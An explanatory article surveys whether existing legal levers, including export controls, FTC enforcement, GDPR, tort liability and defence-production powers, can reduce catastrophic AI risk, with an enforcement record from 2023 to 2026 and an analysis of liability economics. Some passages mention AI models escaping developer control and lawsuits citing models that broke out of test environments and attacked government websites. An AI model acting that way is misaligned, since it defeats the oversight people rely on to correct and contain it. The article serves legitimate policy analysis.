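# Can existing legal powers reduce catastrophic AI risk without new legislation?

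## What the levers are and what they would have to do

A non-legislative lever over artificial intelligence is a legal or contractual power that someone can use on an AI company without first passing a new law about AI. Examples include export licensing, consumer-protection suits, privacy orders, injury claims, wartime production powers and the terms of government contracts. Governments and plaintiffs have so far used these powers on AI companies mostly over fraud, injured users, personal data and foreign access to American technology. It is disputed whether the same powers can reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The question is whether any existing power can require testing before release, keep a model off the market, or limit how capable a model a developer may build.

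### Catastrophic risk and near-term harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems. The usual example is a model that could guide an amateur through making a contagious pathogen. Near-term harm is injury already happening to identifiable people, such as a teenager who hurts himself after a chatbot encouraged it. Near-term harm is smaller in scale, but the teenager's family can go to a court or an agency with a specific victim and date, which nobody can do for an epidemic that has not happened.

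For the larger category, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

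Cyberattacks fall between the two categories. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos, a model Anthropic chose not to release generally in early 2026, could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes people about 20 hours (Ball and Frazier 2026, *Kicking the Tires*). A criminal who uses such a model to lock one hospital's records causes near-term harm, with a victim and a police file. A criminal who uses it on a payment network might do more than $1 billion in damage. On the plain wording of SB 53, that could still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human supervision, and the criminal supplies some. Older powers over computer crime and fraud cover some of these cases. Success against cyberattacks is weaker evidence that existing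 powers would work against pathogens, because a pathogen's first victim may also be the start of the disaster.

### Who holds the levers

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is the fullest survey of the American powers. It tests each power against the demanding goal of a regime that would track and license the hardware for frontier models, the training of the models and their spread. It concludes that existing law cannot deliver such a regime. It then ranks the powers that could deliver parts of one, placing defence-production powers, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection at the top. The table adds European privacy law and lawsuits.

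| Lever | Who holds it | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | A licence before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States |
| Consumer enforcement | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | An end to unfair or deceptive practices |
| Privacy law | European data protection authorities; state attorneys general | Fines and, in Europe, a ban on processing personal data |
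| Private and state lawsuits | Injured people and state governments, before a judge | Damages, or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) |
| Emergency and defence-production powers | The president, mostly through Commerce and other agencies | Company records, priority for government contracts, or a block on dealings with foreign parties |
| Procurement conditions | Federal agencies, as buyers and funders | Terms that a supplier must accept to win or keep a contract |

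Officials use these powers less than a table of them suggests. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey private industry for national defence, also appears to let him allocate materials and facilities as he sees fit, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, no president has used that allocation power since the end of the Cold War. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering section in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. An executive order can put an old statute to new use within weeks, but the next president can end that use just as quickly. The Act also needs periodic renewal. The memorandum gives September 2025 as the end of its last authorisation, though Ball and Frazier, writing in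 May 2026, still shortlisted it among possible grounds for government review of models.

### The four demands

A power reduces catastrophic risk only if it makes a developer do something that lowers the risk. Four demands cover most of what regulators might want, and each intrudes further than the one before:

- disclose information about a model and its dangers;
- submit the model to testing before customers can use it;
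- withhold the model, or release it only on conditions;
- limit its training or its internal use, which is the developer's own running of the model inside the company, before or without release.

Levers also differ in whether they act before or after harm, and in whether they bind one company or all of them. An injured person normally sues after the harm, whereas an exporter needs a licence before exporting. A rule on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of items that need an export licence, applies to every exporter. An is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export, applies only to that company. Contract conditions bind only companies that want the contract, so a developer with enough private customers can turn the contract down.

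Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks, and its biologists have just found that the model could help a trained student make a dangerous virus.

Under a disclosure duty, the developer sends those findings to an agency. Officials can then warn hospitals and laboratories, but they cannot stop the launch without some other power. They also depend on the developer's account of how bad the problem is.

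A testing duty would require developers to let outsiders test their models. In the United States the testers would probably be staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Evaluators would want the model with its refusals switched off, and they would measure how much it adds to what the student could find in a library. That comparison also matters legally, because SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from other sources. Testing corrects a developer who is careless or too optimistic, but a bad result does not by itself stop the developer from going ahead.

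To meet the third demand, the developer might have to cancel the launch, block detailed biology answers for the general public, or admit only verified laboratories. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar with Mythos, giving access to selected private organisations and then to the federal government. With any of these changes, the model would still be on the developer's servers, where a thief could copy it and staff could keep using it.

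Only the fourth demand covers those cases. It could forbid further training that improves the model's skill in virology, or restrict which employees and automated systems may run the model. It may also be the only demand that helps with loss of control. A company using AI systems to build more capable ones with less and less human work (recursive self-improvement) might run its most dangerous model for months without releasing it, which would leave no release to block.

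The same example shows why the two extra questions matter. A suit by the victims' families would come after the outbreak, so it could protect people only if the developer feared being sued and took more care beforehand. An order to one developer does not bind its rivals. Ball and Frazier note that OpenAI developed a model with similar cyber capabilities soon after Anthropic's Mythos. An order that bound only Anthropic would have lost much of its effect at that point.

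### What AI statutes already require

Laws written for AI show what older powers would have to match. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. These provisions cover the first three demands, at least once a model is on the European market, but the Act contains no express power to halt a training run.

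California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. None of these duties lets an official order a test or block a release. The closest the law comes to restricting releases is requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework not to release a model above some danger threshold breaks the law if it does. But the company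 sets that threshold and may change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, goes further than the other two because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which is different from testing a new model for dangerous abilities. The audit requirement starts in 2028, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for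 later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and its official summary rules out private suits under it (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

### Congress and the midterms

The levers matter because Congress had passed no statute on frontier models by early December 2026. The executive branch has addressed some of the risk through voluntary arrangements. An order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on safety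 controls. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards a month later, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. A company that misses those dates breaks its promise but not the law, although Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign.

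The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 made new AI legislation more likely but not certain. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The morning after, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged strong AI legislation "much more likely". But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and President Trump keeps his veto, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) noted. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting it would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that Democrats disagree among themselves over licensing and liability, and predicts that hearings and document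 requests will come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. From January their party will be able to back such requests with subpoenas, so congressional oversight is itself a lever for disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That clause covers both the third and fourth demands. Its inclusion suggests, but does not prove, that the bill's sponsors do not trust existing law to provide this power. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor,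 is now rewriting the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An earlier attempt to override state AI laws by statute failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the year to November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state laws relied on an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

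The elections also strengthened one of the older levers. Democrats took five attorney general offices from Republicans, and WilmerHale expects more investigations under ordinary consumer-protection and privacy law. The pledges it lists from incoming attorneys general mostly concern pricing algorithms and deceptive marketing, and none mentions pathogens or loss of control.

There are three competing views of what existing levers can do. The first is that they reach only near-term harms, because the statutes behind them concern things like injured consumers, personal data and exports. The second is that general law already covers catastrophic risk, since a developer owes the same duties of care as any other dangerous business. Plaintiffs in several 2026 lawsuits have asked courts to stop frontier development on similar grounds. The third is that the executive branch already controls frontier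 models, as its export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed, but without the legal safeguards that a statute would bring.

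## The case that existing levers reach only near-term harms

The first of these views starts from the people each law protects. Congress gave the FTC power over unfair and deceptive practices to protect consumers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, protects "data subjects", the people whose information a company holds. Wrongful-death suits belong to the relatives of someone who has died, copyright belongs to authors and publishers, and export controls guard against foreign adversaries. Anyone using one of these powers must show that a company has wronged, or is about to wrong, someone the law protects. If a company's model could guide an amateur through making a virus, the company has not thereby deceived a buyer, leaked personal data or killed a user, so on this view nobody has legal grounds to act until an epidemic starts.

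Supporters of this view argue that a regulator's power ends once the company corrects the particular violation, even if the model stays as dangerous as before. They can still accept that the powers are strong. Regulators have taken a chatbot off the market in a whole country within days. If the argument is right, the record should show that whenever a company resumed a product or training run that an official had stopped, it did so by changing something unrelated to the model's most dangerous abilities.

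### The record from 2023 to 2026

The last column of the table uses the four demands. It leaves out orders that a plaintiff has requested and no court has granted.

| Date | Actor and target | Legal basis | Harm alleged | Result | Demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority; OpenAI | GDPR, emergency ban on processing | Data breach, unlawful use of data, no age checks | ChatGPT offline in Italy for some weeks | Withhold, in one country |
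| June 2023 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission; Google | GDPR, impact assessment | No assessment supplied before launch | Bard reached the EU a month late | Withhold, for a month |
| June 2024 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission; Meta | GDPR | Training on users' posts | Pause of nearly a year | Limit training, on one body of data |
| August 2024 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission; X | GDPR, urgent court application | Training Grok on users' posts | X agreed to stop | Limit training, on one body of data |
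| September 2024 | FTC; five companies | Consumer protection | Deceptive or unfair uses of AI | Operation AI Comply cases | None, apart from Rytr |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia; Character.AI and Google | Wrongful death | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settlement in January 2026 | None |
| November 2024 | Italy's data protection authority; OpenAI | GDPR, fine | As in 2023 | €15 million; court annulled it in March 2026 | None |
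| December 2024 | FTC; Rytr | Consumer protection | Tool could write fake reviews | Ban on the service; FTC cancelled it a year later | Withhold, for one feature |
| January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority; DeepSeek | GDPR, ban on processing | Handling of Italians' data | Ban still in force in March 2026 | Withhold, in one country |
| August 2025 | Raine family; OpenAI | Product liability, negligence | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending | None so far |
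| September 2025 | FTC; seven chatbot companies | Industry study | Effects of companion chatbots on children | Orders to supply information | Disclose |
| September 2025 | Authors; Anthropic | Copyright | Pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement | None |
| June and October 2026 | Florida, then eight other states; OpenAI | State suits | Harm to users, including children | Pending | None so far |
| July 2026 | Italy's data protection authority; Character.AI | GDPR, fine | Handling of users' data | €158,000 | None |

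Half of these fourteen actions met none of the demands, and none met the demand for testing. European privacy regulators got the strongest results.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), it banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023 and suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. OpenAI had added GPT-4, then the most capable model on sale, to ChatGPT about two weeks before the ban. None of the changes affected what GPT-4 could do, and the Garante would have had the same complaint about a much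 weaker model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has intervened in training itself. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical steps such as removing identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead regulator had used such powers on AI. Both companies could keep training on other data, including the scientific papers from which a model learns virology.

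Italy's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has lasted longest, because the company did not engage with the GDPR's requirements. The ban concerns how DeepSeek handles Italians' data. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone in Italy can download a model and run it at home without sending the company any data. A regulator worried about the model's abilities would have had to restrict downloads first.

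American consumer enforcement has mostly dealt with smaller companies and simpler wrongs. Three of the five cases in the FTC's Operation AI Comply concerned deceptive business opportunities, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. None of the five companies built frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI describes other FTC settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. That remedy is severe, but as in Europe, regulators applied it because of how the data was obtained.

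The fifth case, against Rytr, bears most directly on dangerous models, because the alleged wrong depended on what customers might do with the product. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, and it settled by accepting a ban on any review-writing service. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement, its first step to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy. Under the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier is liable for its customers' deceptions if it wrote the misleading material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or should have known that the customer would use the product to break consumer law. The commissioners found that Rytr had done none of these. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one, and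 the tool had legitimate uses.

A developer whose model could help someone make a virus would have similar defences. The model has many honest uses, no customer has yet made a virus with it, and the developer cannot tell which customer will try. The third situation fits worst because it requires the customer to break consumer law, and releasing a pathogen is a different sort of crime. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer bureau, said when the agency announced its decision that the possibility of misuse alone does not justify condemning a technology.

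Even so, the Rytr reversal does not settle what the FTC could do about a frontier model. The complaint contained almost no evidence of injury, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision to mean that the agency will want such evidence before calling a product unfair. A developer's own test results on pathogens would provide some of that evidence. A later chairman could also return to the FTC's earlier reading, since the agency reversed the order on the same complaint when Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from it in 2024, was chairman.

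Families have come closer than regulators to asking about safety testing. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence over the death of their son Adam. They allege that the company brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They want age checks, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor (ABC7 Chicago, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*). The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, went further when they sued in October 2026, asking for restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). That would make testing a condition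 of access, but only for children, and the tests would presumably concern conversations about self-harm.

No court has ruled on these requests. The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's case after Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings for that and related suits, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The suits over GPT-4o are moving slowly. California's Judicial Council sent cases from several counties to a single San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the February 2026 coordination order. By August the judge had approved the plaintiffs' legal team,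 according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app in the same month as the coordination order and replaced it with newer, more capable models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that critics had found GPT-4o too agreeable. If the lawsuits contributed to the withdrawal, they helped remove a model because of how it interacted with vulnerable users, but they did not limit capability.

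Some recent suits fit the view less well because someone other than the chatbot's user died. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists one case about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, and another brought by the widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University in 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Her claim has the same structure as a claim over a misuse catastrophe, in which a customer gets help from a model and kills strangers. If courts accept it, the law protects more kinds of victim than the view implies, although the plaintiffs could still sue only after someone had died.

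The largest payment came from a copyright settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for works it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the pirated files. It kept its models, and the judge had already ruled that the training itself was lawful. The payment depended on the number of books, so Anthropic would have owed the same for a much weaker model.

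### Why the actions stop where they do

This pattern comes partly from legal limits and partly from choices that other officials could make differently. Only the legal limits support the claim that the levers cannot reach catastrophic risk.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the largest privacy fine in the table on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. The Garante had fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling users too little, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office oversees its cross-border business. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. In February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary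 as its European base, and the Rome court held that the unfinished Italian case should then have moved to Dublin. The judge examined only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds, PPC Land reports. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. The Garante said in March that it could not yet assess whether to appeal.

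The ruling does not change the GDPR's substantive rules, and DeepSeek could not use the same defence because it had no European base. But a developer can change which regulator supervises it by opening an office, even during an investigation. The other national authorities can then act only in emergencies, for up to three months. The Garante has continued to act against other chatbot companies. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reported in July 2026 that the regulator had fined Character.AI.

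Private plaintiffs must have standing, the right to bring a case at all. In American federal courts, that requires an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent, and the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a speculative chain of future events is not enough. Garcia had lost a son, whereas someone who fears that a model will one day help a stranger release a virus shares that fear with everybody else, and the harm depends on several decisions that strangers have not yet made. State courts set their own rules, and state attorneys general can usually sue on the public's behalf without an injury of their own. This helps explain why the plaintiffs now asking courts to restrain AI development include states, along with nonprofits suing under California's law on unfair business practices, as described in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue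 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. But under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property.

Plaintiffs with standing must still prove causation. Near-term cases usually involve one victim and a record of the conversation. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan of roughly 25 days for stopping her medication. According to IBTimes UK, they also allege that the level of the drug in her body after death was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI can contest the link even with such evidence. In the Raine case, it blames Adam Raine's misuse of the product for at least part of what happened. An epidemic would be much harder to trace, and scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. A plaintiff would have to trace the outbreak to a person, then show that the person succeeded because of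 a model and could not have done so with a textbook.

Officials also choose which harms to pursue, and harm to a child is easier to explain to voters than the probability of a catastrophe. The FTC's study of companion chatbots shows that officials may use a power more narrowly than the law allows. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of these products on children. It can demand confidential business information in such a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that it could use this power to track the creation of AI models. The agency could have asked about pathogens in the same orders. Campaigners for stronger regulation have often focused on near-term harms too. The Center for American Progress's chapter *The White House*, which urges the government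 to use its existing powers, proposes contract rules to protect federal contractors' workers from AI management tools. The harms it lists there include biased hiring, loss of privacy and unpaid working time.

Agencies also lack the right expertise. Commentators cited by the Institute for Law & AI consider the FTC an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, which it has not traditionally handled. Many privacy regulators struggle with their existing work. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totaling €47,000, and Ireland's, which supervises most of the large American platforms, has 175 staff, according to PPC Land. With enough money and time, an agency could fix this problem by hiring virologists or borrowing them from a testing institute, but not in the three weeks before a launch.

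### Impact assessments under the GDPR

Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applies before anyone comes to harm. It requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially with new technology. The company must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, and set out its safeguards. If the risk would stay high without further measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it begins. The regulator has eight weeks to give advice, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can use its Article 58 powers, which include banning the processing temporarily or permanently.

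This sequence looks much like the licensing regime that some advocates want for frontier models. It starts before release and also covers training and internal use, because collecting personal data and training on it both count as processing. A determined regulator could use it to obtain documents, delay a launch or stop a training run.

Data protection law has already helped to delay one AI launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the European release of Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard there in July, after talks with the regulator. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google should have made an assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model that had powered Bard. Of the official actions described here, this inquiry comes closest to examining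 whether a developer assessed a large model's risks before training it.

A GDPR impact assessment covers risks to individuals from the use of their data. The developer of a model skilled in virology would list the names, photographs and medical details that its web crawler had collected, along with filters to stop the model from repeating them. It would have no reason to mention the model's virology skill, which comes mostly from published science. If the developer removed all personal data and retrained the model, the GDPR would no longer apply to the training, but the model would be just as skilled in virology.

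Even on a wide reading, Article 35 of the GDPR does not cover the risk of an engineered pathogen. The article refers to the rights of "natural persons" in general, the GDPR's preamble counts physical damage among the possible risks, and someone killed by an engineered virus has lost a right. But the high risk must result from the processing of personal data, and a pathogen lacks that link. The link might hold for a model that picks blackmail victims from personal records or tailors fraudulent messages to each recipient. European regulators have not tried to stretch the text to cover pathogens. The Europe-wide opinion on AI models that the DPC requested during the Meta dispute deals with the legal basis for training and whether a finished model still contains personal data.

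The procedure also relies on the company, which writes the assessment, decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to require a consultation, and does not have to publish the result. A company that skips the assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Cases follow harm

Courts and regulators mostly act after someone has been harmed, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. This record would therefore contain no catastrophic cases even if existing powers fully covered them, so their absence is weak evidence that those powers reach only near-term harms.

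The objection is strongest for injury suits and weaker for powers that officials can use in advance. Meta paused its plan to train on European posts before carrying it out, and the DPC held up Bard before any European customer could use it. Regulators acted early in both cases, but over personal data. By the spring of 2026, the test results on Mythos gave them a public reason to look at capabilities as well. None of the European privacy actions in the table used the GDPR to do so, which is some evidence that regulators see the statute as limited to data.

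Lawsuits filed in 2026 are evidence against this view. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites, and ask for a halt to further development of the most advanced models. Florida, whose original suit concerned harm to children and false claims about safety, asked the court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Plaintiffs asked for these restrictions once there were incidents to cite, which largely fits the objection. All the suits are pending, so it remains unclear what a court can order.

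The record shows that privacy regulators can stop a product within days, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta all resumed without having to make their models less capable. It is poor evidence of how a judge would rule on a claim about catastrophic risk, partly because so many cases ended by agreement. Garcia, the authors, X and Rytr all settled, Meta paused voluntarily under pressure, and the Rome court decided only which regulator had authority. Companies have most reason to settle when they fear losing, so the claims most likely to produce a useful precedent are among the least likely to reach judgment. None of the fourteen actions has yet produced a ruling on whether a court or regulator may keep a model from the public because of what it can do.

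## The case that general law already covers catastrophic risk

The second view starts from the duty everyone has to take reasonable care not to injure other people. Railways, chemical plants and software companies all owe it, and courts have applied it to new technologies without waiting for legislation that mentions them. Supporters argue that the duty also covers an engineered virus, and more strongly than it covers a fake review, because greater possible harm calls for more care.

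The argument relies on negligence, product liability and the FTC's power over unfair practices. Each lets a judge or an agency weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and injured her by breaching it. Companies generally owe this duty to people whom their conduct foreseeably endangers. In the earlier example, the developer's biologists find that its model could help a student make a dangerous virus, so the developer would struggle to call that danger unforeseeable. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

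Whether the developer broke its duty depends on what it could have done. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding this in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose releasing the model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. If a filter on biology answers would halve the chance, the filter is worth $500 million, and a developer that refuses to spend $300 million on it is careless. The calculation includes the whole $10 trillion, however little the developer could pay. This is the best argument for the view, because it means the legal standard of care already rises with the size of the catastrophe.

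The student's crime would not automatically excuse the developer. Courts can hold a company responsible for harm from someone else's crime when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a lock broken after burglars have broken into the building can be held responsible for a later burglary.

Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product, and in many states that includes injuries to bystanders. A design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger at acceptable cost. In the virus example, the obvious alternative is the same model with the biology filter. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though the federal judge in Garcia's suit against Character.AI let product claims go forward in 2025.

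Negligence law has a gap, however, because the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If a model escapes its developer's control in a way that no known technique could have prevented, the developer may have done everything a careful company would do, short of deciding not to build the model. Juries seldom ask whether a lawful business should have stayed out of an activity altogether.

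Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in an essay for Noema that the law should treat frontier AI like blasting or keeping wild animals. Judges usually ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous even when everyone takes care, and whether it is uncommon. Developers would point out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but a plaintiff could reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models.

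### What a developer cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such defendants as taking too little care.

In the example, a developer that can pay at most $1 trillion can lose no more than that, however many people die. Its expected liability is a ten-thousandth of that amount, or $100 million, which is a tenth of the expected loss to everyone. The $300 million filter easily passes Hand's test, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Even if the filter protected the developer from all liability, it would reduce its expected liability by only $100 million. Under strict liability the reduction falls to $50 million, because the developer would still have to pay if the epidemic happened despite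 the filter. Strict liability can therefore weaken the incentive to buy a known safeguard when a company cannot pay in full, although it helps with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent.

The $1 trillion figure is generous because Anthropic's shares would lose much of their value after a catastrophe. The company's share sale in November 2026 valued it at over $1 trillion, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026), but its cash is a better guide to what it could pay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about $131 billion on hand before the sale, and Protos puts the expected proceeds at up to about $117 billion. Together they would cover about $250 billion of damages, which would reduce the expected liability in the example to $25 million.

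Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, much of it for future purchases, and suppliers could claim for broken contracts if the company went bankrupt. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

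This calculation assumes that a developer cares only about money, which overstates the problem. A catastrophe could also harm the developer's own staff, and executives may fear prison or disgrace. But those motives exist without tort law, so they are not evidence that liability works.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. His solution, the best known, is to collect the money earlier. When a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, and the harm is related to a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

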